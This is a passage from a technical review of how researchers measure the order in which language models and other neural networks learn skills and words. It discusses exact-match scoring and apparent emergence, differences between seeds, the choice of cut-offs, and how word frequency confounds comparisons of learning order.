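The same study trained six sizes of model with three seeds each. The step at which a model learned a hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds, but the models always learned the easy tasks early and the hard ones late.

### Exact-match scoring

Many tests count an answer as right only if it matches the correct one exactly. Suppose skill X needs an answer of five tokens and skill Y an answer of one. The table shows accuracy in percent at seven checkpoints, assuming that the model gets each token of X right independently of the others:

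| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, single tokens | 40 | 55 | 70 | 80 | 88 | 94 | 97 |
| X, whole answers | 1 | 5 | 17 | 33 | 53 | 73 | 86 |
| Y, whole answers | 20 | 30 | 42 | 55 | 68 | 78 | 85 |

With a 50% accuracy threshold, the model learns Y at checkpoint 4. It learns X at checkpoint 2 if we score single tokens, but only at checkpoint 5 if we require the whole answer to match exactly. Exact matching therefore dates X after Y, even though the model is better at each token of X than at Y at every checkpoint.

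If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, it gets an answer of *m* tokens right with probability *p*^*m*. To reach an accuracy of *c* on whole answers, it needs

*p* = *c*^(1/*m*)

For a 50% cut-off, this is 0.50 for one token, 0.87 for five and 0.93 for ten.

Exact matching also makes learning look more sudden. Between checkpoints 3 and 6, accuracy on whole answers to X rises from 17% to 73%, while accuracy on single tokens rises only from 70% to 94%.

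The formula overestimates the delay when errors cluster. If a model gets every token right on half the problems and every token wrong on the rest, its per-token and whole-answer accuracy are both 50%, but the formula predicts a whole-answer accuracy of 3%.

Problems with several steps can cause the same delay even when the final answer is a single token. To work out 3 + 4 and then multiply by 2, a model has to add and multiply correctly. If it gets each step right 80% of the time and an error in either makes the answer wrong, it will be right only about 64% of the time.

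### Sudden emergence or a scoring effect

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, often with an abrupt jump in between. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring rules can create such jumps. In their model, the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, so the probability *p* of getting a token right rises smoothly. Accuracy on whole answers of *m* tokens is roughly *p*^*m*, which stays near zero and then climbs steeply. The expected number of wrong tokens is roughly *m*(1 − *p*), which falls linearly as *p* rises.

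Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models in the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy seemed to jump with model size when answers were four or five digits long. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to reach the right answer, performance improved smoothly with model size.

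A low but nonzero accuracy can also go undetected on a small test. A model with a true accuracy of 1% will score zero on 100 problems about 37% of the time. With more test problems, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored above chance.

They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. Two scoring rules, exact match and picking the right option in a multiple-choice question, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on an earlier list. This figure would mean more if we knew what share of all the tests used those rules. In a more direct test, they scored Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice tasks using the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, and the jumps in performance disappeared.

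Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cut-off rose abruptly.

They said they were not claiming that real emergence is impossible, and later work has found jumps that remain when the score is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested training checkpoints on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score all started to improve once the model's overall loss fell below a certain level. That turning point may mark when the models learned to handle multiple-choice questions, rather than when they learned the subjects.

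Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*: runs with different seeds split into successes and failures. They trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models mostly succeeded and others mostly failed, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful models grew gradually. A researcher who trained one model per size could see a jump only because one seed failed and the next succeeded.

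To check whether exact matching had caused the split, Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by its largest token loss and averaged the scores over problems. They chose the largest loss because errors are rare and an average over all tokens would hide them. The split remained. This score changes continuously with the model's probabilities, but it doesn't fully resolve Schaeffer and colleagues' objection, because one poorly predicted token can dominate the score for a long answer.

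Their experiment with MMLU avoids this problem. They took a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture:

| Share of MMLU questions in training | Result across 80 resets |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most models near 0% accuracy |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
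| More than 20% | All models around or above 25% |

Guessing among the four options gives 25% accuracy, so models near 0% were not producing valid answers. With the 10% mixture, the models' losses on MMLU also split into groups, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (*p* < 0.001). But the distribution of their training losses had one smooth peak. These runs all started from the same pretrained model, so they may differ less than fully separate runs would.

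In a third experiment, on grammar, Zhao and colleagues trained 80 small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler wrong one. Most of the six-layer models applied the correct rule to all the test sentences, but some applied the wrong rule to all of them. The accuracies of the three-layer models clustered around a single peak at about 70%.

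*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, takes a similar middle position, concluding that graded scores smooth out some jumps but that runs with different seeds still split. Both sides of the dispute matter for learning order. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument implies that answer length can shift the date assigned to a skill, and a graded score still needs a cut-off. When runs split, their average accuracy may not describe any of them, so researchers should apply the cut-off to each run separately.

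### The same skill in fifty Pythia models

Zhao and colleagues looked at finished models. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed the same kind of variation during training. They used ten Pythia seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and tested four skills:

- repeating a string of numbers
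- completing a word that appeared earlier in the text
- continuing a numbered list
- working out from a sentence about two people which of them receives something

Each test was a single item with one correct next token, so answer length could not affect the date.

Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat the string, while others of the same size did. At 160 and 410 million parameters, the models from all ten seeds learned it, but at different times. Larger models learned it earlier on average and more reliably. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighboring checkpoints, so the sudden change in accuracy did not come from scoring only the top choice. However, the probability could have risen gradually within the 1,000 steps that usually separate checkpoints.

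If the final model got an item right, Baherwani and colleagues used binary search to find when the model first did so. This method repeatedly tests the checkpoint in the middle of the remaining range and keeps the earlier or later half. It takes about eight tests, instead of testing all 154 checkpoints in a run, but it assumes that a model never gets the item wrong again after first getting it right. They report that this assumption held in practice.

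When the assumption fails, binary search still finds a change from wrong to right, but not necessarily the first or the last one. Example C in the table of right and wrong answers shows this:

| Run | Answers at checkpoints 0 to 7 | First correct | Binary search | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Seed 2 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

In seed 1 the search happens to find the first correct prediction, and in seed 2 it finds a date that neither of the other rules gives. Testing every checkpoint would take little compute for models this small, since 50 models with 154 checkpoints each need 7,700 answers per item.

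Failing a single item is also weak evidence that a model never learned a skill. Baherwani and colleagues found that one model can learn different items of the same task at different times. When they compared several copying items in the 410-million-parameter models, they kept only seeds that had learned all of them, and their table includes seven of the ten seeds. Apparently the other three failed at least one item, although all ten had passed the main one.

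To find out what changed at the jump, they looked at attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier tokens it reads from. They took the first checkpoint that got an item right and the one before it. They then ran the earlier model with one head's attention pattern copied from the later model and measured how much the probability of the right token rose. They ranked the heads by this increase and copied the patterns of the top 16 together.

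This recovered most of the skill in the earlier checkpoint. Because the heads were chosen for their effect on the same item, some improvement was almost guaranteed, but not enough to close most of the gap. The rest of the earlier model was evidently almost ready to do the task. An accuracy date can therefore mark when the model learned the last missing part of a skill, even though it may have learned the other parts much earlier.

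Baherwani and colleagues also trained small models on an artificial task with 16 outputs, each of which depended on three of 16 input bits. The models learned the outputs one at a time in sudden steps, but in a different order with each seed. The outputs were designed to be about equally hard, so nothing in the data would make the models learn one before another. Models probably learn skills in the same order only if the skills differ in difficulty or in how often they appear in the training data.

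### Ninety-one tasks in ten language models

Liu and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of skill dates across language models. They argue that models learn skills in a stable order, with simple skills before the combinations that use them. They tested models on 91 tasks, 53 simple and 38 composite, scored by exact match. A composite task chains operations, such as translating "hello" into Spanish and then writing the result backward.

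Liu and colleagues tested models from four families (OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia) with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 checkpoints of each model from its first trillion tokens of training, or first 300 billion for Pythia. They dated each task to the first checkpoint where accuracy was above the cut-off, and ranked all the tasks a model had not learned by the end as tied for last.

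Copying and simple questions about what a pronoun refers to came first in all the models. Changing letters to upper or lower case came next, followed by word forms such as plurals, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Multistep arithmetic and the harder composite tasks came late or never. With an 80% accuracy cut-off, the rank correlation between the orders in which two models learned the tasks ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 over 45 pairs, with a mean of 0.81.

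In 54 of 76 comparisons, a composite task passed the accuracy cut-off no earlier than either of the two simple tasks it was built from. It passed before one of them in 19 cases and before both in three. The scoring partly explains this order. If a model has to get both operations right, its accuracy on the composite will usually be lower than on either operation alone, so it will pass the cut-off later even if combining them adds no difficulty.

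All three cases in which the composite came before both of its parts involved finding a first letter. The simple version of that task may just have had harder test items, since it uses sentences, such as "the cat went up the tree", while some composites use a single word, such as "AFGHANISTAN".

Liu and colleagues also predicted a composite task's whole accuracy curve from the curves of other tasks. They represented each task by the model's internal activations when it answered correctly, and gave more weight to tasks with similar activations. The predictions accounted for about 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. This result doesn't depend on a cut-off, so it is good evidence that learning within a model is orderly. But each prediction uses other tasks in the same model, so the result can't show that two models learn tasks in the same order.

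### Four cut-offs compared

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison between models with four definitions of "learned":

| Cut-off | Mean rho | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy for three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Half of the model's best accuracy on the task | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's best accuracy on the task | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

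These figures cover nine models and 36 pairs, while the main result also includes Pythia-2.8B, for a total of ten models and 45 pairs. Removing that model's nine pairs from the main table changes the mean only from 0.81 to 0.82, so its absence can't explain the large gap between absolute and relative cut-offs. The comparison also lists 93 to 107 tasks per pair instead of 91, so it evidently used a slightly different set of tasks.

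For some pairs of models, the choice of cut-off greatly changes the correlation. Pythia-1.4B and OLMo-2 13B, for example, correlate at 0.72 with a cut-off of 50% accuracy, but at 0.09 with a cut-off of half each model's best accuracy.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the order in which models learn tasks is less consistent under relative cut-offs because a weak model can meet them without being competent. For example, a model whose accuracy on a task never rises above 4% reaches half of its best accuracy at 2%, perhaps very early in training. Relative loss thresholds have the same problem. Liu and colleagues argue that an absolute cut-off marks when a model can really do the task, and that models reach these points in the same order.

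They define a relative cut-off as a fraction of a model's own best score, so every model meets it by the time it reaches that score. Their claim that a stronger model might never meet one therefore can't be right.

The effect of guessing gives some support to their main explanation. Random guessing scores 20% on five-option questions, so a model whose best accuracy is 30% can pass a threshold of half its best, or 15%, as soon as it produces valid answers. A model can also pass the 50% cut-off by guessing. Three of the logic tasks have 12 questions each, with two possible answers per question, and a model guessing at random has a 39% chance of getting more than half right on each task. Its chance of reaching an 80% cut-off is about 2%.

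The results within families are harder to explain. When the cut-off is half of each model's best accuracy, the three Pythia models correlate with one another at 0.75 to 0.87, and the three OLMo-2 models at only 0.43 to 0.58. Pythia includes the smallest models in the comparison, so weakness alone doesn't lower agreement. Perhaps the Pythia models fail at the same tasks and improve slightly on them in the same way.

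### Tasks that neither model learned

Another possible explanation is that the absolute figures are too high. An absolute cut-off puts all the tasks that both models failed in a tie for last place, which raises rho. A relative cut-off breaks up this group because it dates any task on which the model ever scores above zero.

When a model's best accuracy on a task is 100%, a cut-off at half its best is the same as a 50% cut-off. When its best is 90%, the cut-offs are 45% and 50%, and the model will often pass both at the same checkpoint. The drop from 0.86 to 0.53 must therefore come mainly from tasks that at least one of the models never did well.

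Here is a made-up case with six tasks, where dates are in billions of tokens and both models reach the same best accuracy:

| Task | Best accuracy | 50% cut-off: model 1, model 2 | Half of best: model 1, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20, 40 | 20, 40 |
| B | 100% | 40, 20 | 40, 20 |
| C | 100% | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
| D | 8% | never, never | 10, 80 |
| E | 8% | never, never | 50, 30 |
| F | 8% | never, never | 80, 10 |

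Rho is 0.94 with the absolute cut-off, −0.6 with the relative cut-off, and 0.5 among the three tasks that the models actually learned. The absolute figure is too high because of the tie for last place, and the relative figure is too low because the relative cut-off ranks tasks D to F by meaningless dates.

The effect of ties in the real data depends on how many tasks the models failed. Twelve of the 91 tasks are composites that require writing a word backward, and Liu and colleagues mention that accuracy on such composites was usually zero throughout training. The smaller models probably failed many other tasks too. By the formula for ties given earlier, an overall rho of 0.86 would imply a rho among the learned tasks of about 0.81 if both models failed the same 10% of tasks, 0.67 if they failed the same 25%, and close to zero if they failed the same half.

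This is only a hypothesis, but Liu and colleagues' data should be enough to test it. Hugging Face's *elemental tasks* page, where they share their data, lists a dataset of model trajectories. If it contains each model's accuracy on each task at each checkpoint, a reanalysis could take four steps:

1. For each pair of models and each cut-off, count the tasks that both models learned, that only one learned and that neither learned.
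2. Recalculate rho using only the tasks that both models learned by the absolute cut-off.
3. Use the same tasks to recalculate rho for the relative cut-offs.
4. Check how the original analysis dated tasks with zero accuracy throughout. Half of zero is zero, so a literal reading of the relative rule would count them as learned at the first checkpoint, and they would tie for first place.

The absolute and relative results should be similar on this smaller set, because the models did well on most of these tasks. If rho is still about 0.8 for both, ties had little effect and Liu and colleagues' explanation is probably right. If rho falls to about 0.5, ties account for much of the apparent agreement.

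Some fall is likely in any case, because leaving out unlearned tasks also removes real agreement, so the reanalysis should also report the overlap between the two sets of learned tasks. Liu and colleagues tested only one run of each model, but they could check how reliable the dates are by testing the same tasks on the ten seeds of Pythia-410M.

### Relative cut-offs for seeds of one model

Relative cut-offs can still work well for comparing seeds of one model, because the seeds usually reach similar best scores. If three seeds reach best accuracies of 58%, 60% and 62% on a task, a cut-off at half of each seed's best is 29%, 30% and 31%. These cut-offs are nearly the same, so no seed is dated much earlier just because its best accuracy is lower.

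A relative cut-off also lets us date tasks that a model only partly learns. With an 80% cut-off, all three of these seeds would fail the task and tie for last place, even though each has clearly improved. The order in which different seeds make such improvements may be worth measuring, especially in small models that master few tasks.

For multiple-choice tests, the cut-off should start from the accuracy of guessing:

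cut-off = guessing + *α* × (best − guessing)

where *α* is the chosen fraction. With four options, a best accuracy of 45% and *α* = 0.5, the cut-off is 35%. Half of the best would be 22.5%, which is below the 25% that guessing gives.

Zhao and colleagues and Baherwani and colleagues found that seeds don't always reach similar best scores. If a fourth seed's best score on the task is 4%, half of that is a cut-off of only 2%, so the seed may seem to learn the task first. A safer rule is to use half the median best score as the cut-off for every seed, and to give no date to a seed that never reaches it. The median here is 59%, so the cut-off is 29.5%. The first seed reaches this easily, but the fourth never does and so gets no date.

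## How data frequency shapes the measured order

"The" appears in text far more often than "giraffe", so two language models trained on the same text will probably both learn "the" first, even if they have little else in common. Shared word frequencies can therefore make learning orders agree, while different frequencies can make them disagree even when the same things are hard for both models.

### Exposures needed divided by frequency

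The simplest way to describe this is to suppose that a model learns an item once it has seen it a certain number of times:

learning time = exposures needed/frequency

Suppose item A occurs once per 1,000 tokens and takes 100 exposures to learn, so the model learns it after 100,000 tokens. Item B is easier and takes only 10 exposures, but it occurs once per 100,000 tokens, so the model learns it later, after a million tokens.

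Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

log(learning time) = log(exposures needed) − log(frequency)

Suppose that across items, log frequency has a variance of 4, log exposures needed has a variance of 1, and the two are unrelated. Log learning time then has a variance of 5. If these variances hold for two models, their log learning times correlate at

(4*r*_f + *r*_n)/5

where *r*_f is the correlation between the log frequencies in their training data and *r*_n is the correlation between the log exposures they need.

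| Training data | Exposures needed | *r*_f | *r*_n | Correlation of log learning times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Unrelated | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Unrelated frequencies | Identical | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Different, with similar frequencies | Unrelated | 0.78 | 0 | 0.62 |

In the first row, the two models' difficulty rankings are unrelated, yet their learning orders look very similar. In the second, the difficulty rankings are identical, but the different frequencies hide this. The third row uses a real correlation from Chang and Bergen, who compared their models' training text (books and Wikipedia) with speech to children and found that the log frequencies of the words on the children's checklist correlated at 0.78. Training two models on different text is therefore only a partial safeguard against similarity caused by shared word frequencies.

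Researchers on child language have used similar models for years. In these models, a child learns a word once the number of times they have heard it reaches a threshold. Frank estimated that this threshold falls steeply as children get older. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after hearing it a few times. If rarer words needed proportionally fewer exposures, frequency would not affect the order of learning.

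The exposure model also assumes that exposures add up, however far apart they are. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, tested this with small networks trained on a mixture of common tasks and a rare one. They withheld the rare task for stretches of, for example, 1,280 training steps, then presented it in a concentrated batch, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch but lost it before the next, while wide networks retained it and built on it. The number of exposures needed is therefore not a fixed property of an item, and a small network may never learn the item no matter how many exposures it gets.

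### Regressions on word frequency

Chang and Bergen measured how well a word's log frequency predicts its age of acquisition, the training step at which its surprisal falls halfway from the random-guess level to its lowest value. Log frequency alone explained 91% to 94% of the variance in their four models. Adding sentence length, word length, concreteness and part of speech barely improved the prediction. The words that all the models learned first, such as "and" and "the", were among the 3% most frequent, and those they learned last, such as "giraffe" and "zebra", were among the 15% least frequent.

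If log frequency explains a share *R*² of the variance in learning times in each of two models, and the learning times are otherwise unrelated, they correlate at *R*². These figures therefore imply that the learning times of two such models would correlate at more than 0.9 because of frequency alone.

In children, frequency alone explained about 1% of the variance, and all five predictors together explained 43%. The 1% figure understates how much frequency matters to children because it pools all kinds of words, and children learn common function words such as "if" late. Within one kind of word, the relation can be strong. *From Exposure to Expectation* (Portillo López, 2026) found a rank correlation of −0.59 between the frequency of 225 Spanish nouns in speech to children and the age at which children learn them. In Ficarra and colleagues' regression for English, frequency alone explained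 0.4% of the variance in children's ages of acquisition, but adding it to the other predictors raised the total from 36.3% to 41.7%. Language models still depend on frequency far more than children do.

For individual tokens in context, frequency explains less. Chang and colleagues found that it accounted for 76.3% of the variance in age of acquisition over a million tokens. They calculated this for averages over five runs. Since single runs correlated at 0.84, the share in a single run should be about 67%, because a single run contains more noise. Frequency by itself would then make two runs correlate at 0.67. After removing it, the runs would still correlate at about

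(0.84 − 0.67)/(1 − 0.67) = 0.52

So most of the agreement comes from frequency, but there is also a real shared order among equally common tokens.

### N-grams and shared stages

An n-gram model predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences. A unigram model uses only each word's overall frequency, while a 5-gram model also uses the four words before it. We might expect a neural network to learn a token earlier if its 5-gram probability is high, because the network has often seen it after the same four words.

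After accounting for frequency, Chang and colleagues found that 5-gram probability explained only another 0.1 percentage points of the variance in age of acquisition, the point at which a model has made half of its improvement on a token. It explained another 32.5 points of the variance in final surprisal, where frequency alone explained 26.8%. Frequency mostly predicts when a model reaches that halfway point, and local context adds much more information about how good the final prediction is.

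The small effect was also in an unexpected direction, with more likely 5-grams learned slightly later. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the never-learned tokens described earlier, to which a halfway cut-off assigns learning times that are too early. Any such errors in the learning times carry over into a regression on them.

N-grams are more informative about the stages models go through. At step 100, 99.8% of the tokens that Chang and colleagues' models generated were "the", a comma or a period. The models' predictions came closest to word frequencies at around step 1,000, and then to 2-grams, 3-grams, 4-grams and 5-grams in turn. The five runs were also most similar to one another almost exactly when they matched word frequencies, so early agreement between runs is largely agreement about which words are common.

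Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found the same stages in a much wider range of models. They tested 1,418 checkpoints of models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. Most were transformers, the standard design for language models, but some used two other designs, Mamba and RWKV. At each checkpoint, they predicted the log probability that the model gave to each word from three things:

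- the word's frequency
- its 5-gram probability
- its similarity in meaning to the words before it

These explained 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model, when frequency had its strongest effect. The share explained then fell as the models learned subtler patterns, but even for the largest models it never dropped below 50% after the first few dozen steps.

This is impressive evidence that very different models develop in the same way, but it concerns probabilities at each checkpoint, not learning times. A study could find the same stages in two models even if their learning orders for equally common words were unrelated. The agreement between models could also come from similarities in their training data. Each model trained on one of two large text collections, which evidently have similar word statistics, since n-grams counted in the other collection predicted a model's behavior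 nearly as well as n-grams from its own.

### Frequency built into the cut-off

Common words have a second advantage besides more exposures, and it comes from the way we define learning. In one of Chang and Bergen's models, a random guess has a surprisal of 14.9 bits. If the model's best surprisal on a word is 2 bits, the halfway cut-off is

(14.9 + 2)/2 = 8.45 bits

Suppose the word makes up 1% of the text. If a model ignores context and always gives the word a probability of 0.01, the word's surprisal is −log₂ 0.01 ≈ 6.6 bits. This already passes the cut-off, so the word counts as learned before the model uses context.

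The table shows how far a word's surprisal still has to fall once the model knows its frequency, assuming a best surprisal of 2 bits each time:

| Frequency of the word | Surprisal from frequency alone | Further fall needed to reach 8.45 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 | 4.8 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 8.2 |

Only words more common than about 1 in 350 tokens pass the threshold on frequency alone, and few words are that common. The rarer a word is, the more help it needs from context. A word that occurs once in 1,000 tokens needs only a little, but for one that occurs once in 100,000, frequency alone gives a surprisal worse than a random guess. In Chang and Bergen's model, for example, the surprisal of "lollipop" rose early in training as the model learned how rare the word is.

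One remedy is a unigram baseline, which replaces the surprisal of a random guess with the surprisal from word frequency alone. The cut-off becomes (6.6 + 2)/2 = 4.3 bits for the 1-in-100 word and 9.3 bits for the 1-in-100,000 word. Each word's date then marks when the model has made half of the improvement that comes from using context.

The baseline creates two new problems. The first is that an untrained model can already meet the cut-off for a rare word. For a word that occurs once in 10 million tokens, frequency alone gives a surprisal of 23.3 bits. If the model's best is 8 bits, the cut-off is 15.6 bits, which an untrained model already meets. Researchers should therefore look for the crossing only after the model has learned to predict from frequency. The second problem is that noise could easily determine the date for words where context hardly helps. If the model's best on the 1-in-100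 word were 6.2 bits, context would improve the prediction by only 0.4 bits in total. Researchers should set a minimum improvement and give no date to words that fall below it.

Even with a unigram baseline, common words will probably come first in the measured order, because they appear more often in training and so give the model more chances to learn their contexts.

The halfway rule is not the only reason for frequency's large share, as Ficarra and colleagues' results suggest. They dated words by when their curves stopped changing, and calculated how much of the variance log frequency explained for different measures in the same models:

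| Measure | Share explained by log frequency |
|---|---|
| Surprisal where the word occurs | 61.4% |
| Surprisal where it does not occur | 6.3% |
| Difference from a much larger model, where the word occurs | 57.2% |
| Difference from a much larger model, where it does not occur | 1.3% |

So whether frequency dominates the learning order depends on what we count as knowing a word. The other predictors also explained very little of the second and fourth measures, so the low figures for frequency don't necessarily mean that these measures capture difficulty better. In the sample of eight words described earlier, the dates on the second measure were close together. Some of these dates may be mostly noise. Comparing them between seeds would show whether the order is stable.

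### Common classes and default answers

The default answers of image classifiers, described earlier, are a bigger problem when one class is much more common than the others. Suppose 75% of the images are cats and the rest are dogs, and a network labels every image a cat before it can tell the two apart. Measuring by first correct prediction then counts every cat image as learned at this stage and the dog images as learned later.

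If two networks both do this, so that the cats tie for first place, and then learn the dogs in unrelated orders, the rank correlation between their learning orders is 0.97. The formula for unlearned items also gives this figure, because a tie for first place has the same effect as a tie for last. Requiring stable correctness doesn't fix the problem, since a cat that the network never gets wrong afterward keeps its early date.

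The equivalent of a unigram baseline would be to count a cat image as learned only once the network gives "cat" a clearly higher probability for that image than it does on average. Comparing learning orders within each class is simpler, because the network's default probability for a class is the same for every image in it.

Word frequency can create this kind of default in language models. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. They trained the models, which had 163 million parameters, on ordinary text plus a small amount of text about the comparisons. At each checkpoint, they tested what best predicted the model's choice: how often each name had appeared in training so far, its position in the question, or the true answer.

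When 0.1% of the training text was about the task, the models first chose the more common name, later the name in a particular position, and finally the right answer. Early in training, accuracy was high only on pairs where the right answer was much more common than the other name. Dating learning by the first correct prediction would mark these pairs as learned early, although the model had learned nothing about the countries' sizes.

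The reverse can happen to items that follow a rare rule. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) trained small models on artificial data in which a copying rule usually applied but a rarer rule sometimes overrode it. In all ten runs, accuracy temporarily fell below chance. A model that has learned only the common rule will get the exceptions wrong more often than one that guesses. The first correct predictions on the exceptions may therefore come very early, by luck, or late.

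### Counting exposures

We can control for frequency by measuring learning time in exposures instead of steps. If a model learns a word at step 10,000, we count how many times the word had appeared by then. In the exposure model, this count is exactly the number of exposures needed to learn the word.

It is hard to know what counts as an exposure. A search for a fact's exact wording misses paraphrases and hints. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) notes that a model can also infer an answer from related facts or make an educated guess, so the number of direct mentions may understate how much evidence it had. The paper plots how well a model recalls facts against how often it has seen them, instead of using a single learning time.

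*The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that it is hard to estimate how often a fact appears in the training data, even with full access to that data. It therefore uses invented facts, such as made-up cures for made-up diseases, which can't already be in the text. Researchers insert every exposure themselves, so they control how many times the model sees each fact.

*What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) used inserted facts to show that models needed more exposures when they trained with FP4, a format that stores numbers in only four bits to save computation. On synthetic data, FP4 raised the loss by about 1.0 to 1.2 bits for facts the model had seen one to four times, but by at most 0.1 bits for facts it had seen 32 times or more. The overall loss hardly reflects this delay because common facts dominate it. In natural text, models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer, so exposure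 counts give only a lower bound on how many exposures those facts need.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) set a target for how fast a model should learn some fictional knowledge and adjusted the data during training to meet it. The target was for the probability of the right answer to rise steadily from 0 to 0.08. The program doubled the number of inserted texts when the model fell behind and halved it when the model got ahead. The total number of texts gives an estimate of how many exposures the model needed. The estimate applies only to that schedule, and another language model wrote the texts, which may have made them less informative than natural ones.

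Counting exposures can also overcorrect. Suppose a model learns words at times that have nothing to do with their frequency, perhaps because many of them depend on a grammatical skill that appears at a certain point. The number of exposures by then is

exposures at learning = learning time × frequency

so common words appear to need more exposures just because they are common. If log frequency has a variance of 4 and log learning time has a variance of 1, two models with unrelated learning times will correlate at 0.8 in exposures. This is the original problem in reverse. It is safer to report the order in both steps and exposures, and to be suspicious if the models agree on only one.

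### Matched items and partial correlation

Matching avoids the division by comparing only items that are about equally common. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) does this for grammar tests made of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical point. It varies word frequency while keeping the type of test the same. Language models gave lower probabilities to sentences with rarer words, so the change in vocabulary had the intended effect.

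Matching on frequency works well when researchers can write the items themselves. With existing words, it can produce an unrepresentative sample because frequency is related to many other word properties. In Chang and Bergen's data, log frequency correlated at −0.64 with concreteness and at −0.49 with word length. No animal name is as common as "the", so a matched set has to leave out both or rely on unusual nouns and function words.

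Partial correlation keeps all the items and removes the part of each learning time that frequency predicts. If two models' log learning times correlate at *r* and each correlates with log frequency at *q*, the partial correlation is

(*r* − *q*²)/(1 − *q*²)

For two models with the same data and unrelated needs, *r* = 0.8 and *q*² = 0.8, so the partial correlation is 0, as it should be. When the training data differ, each model's learning times must be adjusted for the frequencies in its own data. This adjustment would raise the correlation in the second row of the first table from 0.2 to 1.

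In Portillo López's study, controlling for frequency and word length greatly weakened the evidence that children learn predictable words earlier. Surprisal from three language models correlated with the age at which children learn Spanish nouns, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.31. After these controls, surprisal explained at most another 1.1% of the variance, and none of its effects was statistically reliable.

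The control is only as good as the frequency data, however. *FreqBLiMP*, for example, takes its frequencies from an external word list, not from the models' own training text. If the list is imperfect, partial correlation removes only some of the effect of frequency and leaves the rest looking like shared difficulty. For two models with the same data and unrelated needs, the results would be:

| Correlation between measured and true log frequency | Partial correlation left over |
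|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.28 |
| 0.78 | 0.61 |

The two lists of adult Spanish that Portillo López used had a correlation of 0.95, which is very good for word lists. Even with lists that agree this closely, two models with nothing in common except their data would seem to share a modest learning order. If the lists differed as much as speech to children differs from books, the models would seem to share a strong one.

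Chang and Bergen found that a curve fitted the relation between word frequency and learning time slightly better than a straight line for two of their models, especially among very common words. If a straight-line control for frequency leaves the same curve in the learning times of both models being compared, that also looks like agreement between them.

### Changing the frequencies in the data

Statistical controls can only estimate what would happen if items were equally common, but with enough computing power, researchers can train a model on data with equal frequencies. Chan and colleagues did this for the names of countries and people. In their natural training text, a few names are very common and most are rare. In the full collection they sampled, for example, China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million. The researchers chose passages so that each name appeared about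 equally often, and did the same for the added text about comparisons. They then trained models on every combination of natural and equal frequencies, with three seeds each.

The early preference for common names was strong when the ordinary text had natural frequencies, whatever the frequencies in the added text. The preference was much weaker when names in the ordinary text were equally common, and it nearly disappeared when names were balanced in both kinds of text. The models also began to choose according to the true answer soonest when both were balanced. Because the researchers changed the frequencies and the order of events changed with them, these results are much stronger evidence that frequency affects what models learn first than a regression would give.

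The exact reason is less clear. Balancing the names gives the model more text about rare countries, which could help it learn their sizes. It also removes a shortcut that works in natural data, where choosing the more common name is often right because larger countries tend to appear in text more often (the correlation between log area and log frequency is 0.62).

Researchers can't make every word equally common in natural text. A passage about Luxembourg also contains "the", and removing every extra "the" would make the text ungrammatical.

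When Chan and colleagues varied the amount of text about comparisons from none to 1% of the data, the models' preference for common names still peaked at step 200 and faded by step 1,000. But the models never learned the right method with 0.01% or less. They started to learn it around step 2,500 with 0.1%, and within the first 1,000 steps with 1%. This suggests that below some frequency, a model may not learn a skill in the time available, whereas the exposure model predicts only a delay.

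Huang and colleagues varied frequency and complexity separately. In their theory, each task is made up of features, and each feature has a strength, which is how much of the task it accounts for. A network with room for a limited number of features keeps the ones with the highest utility:

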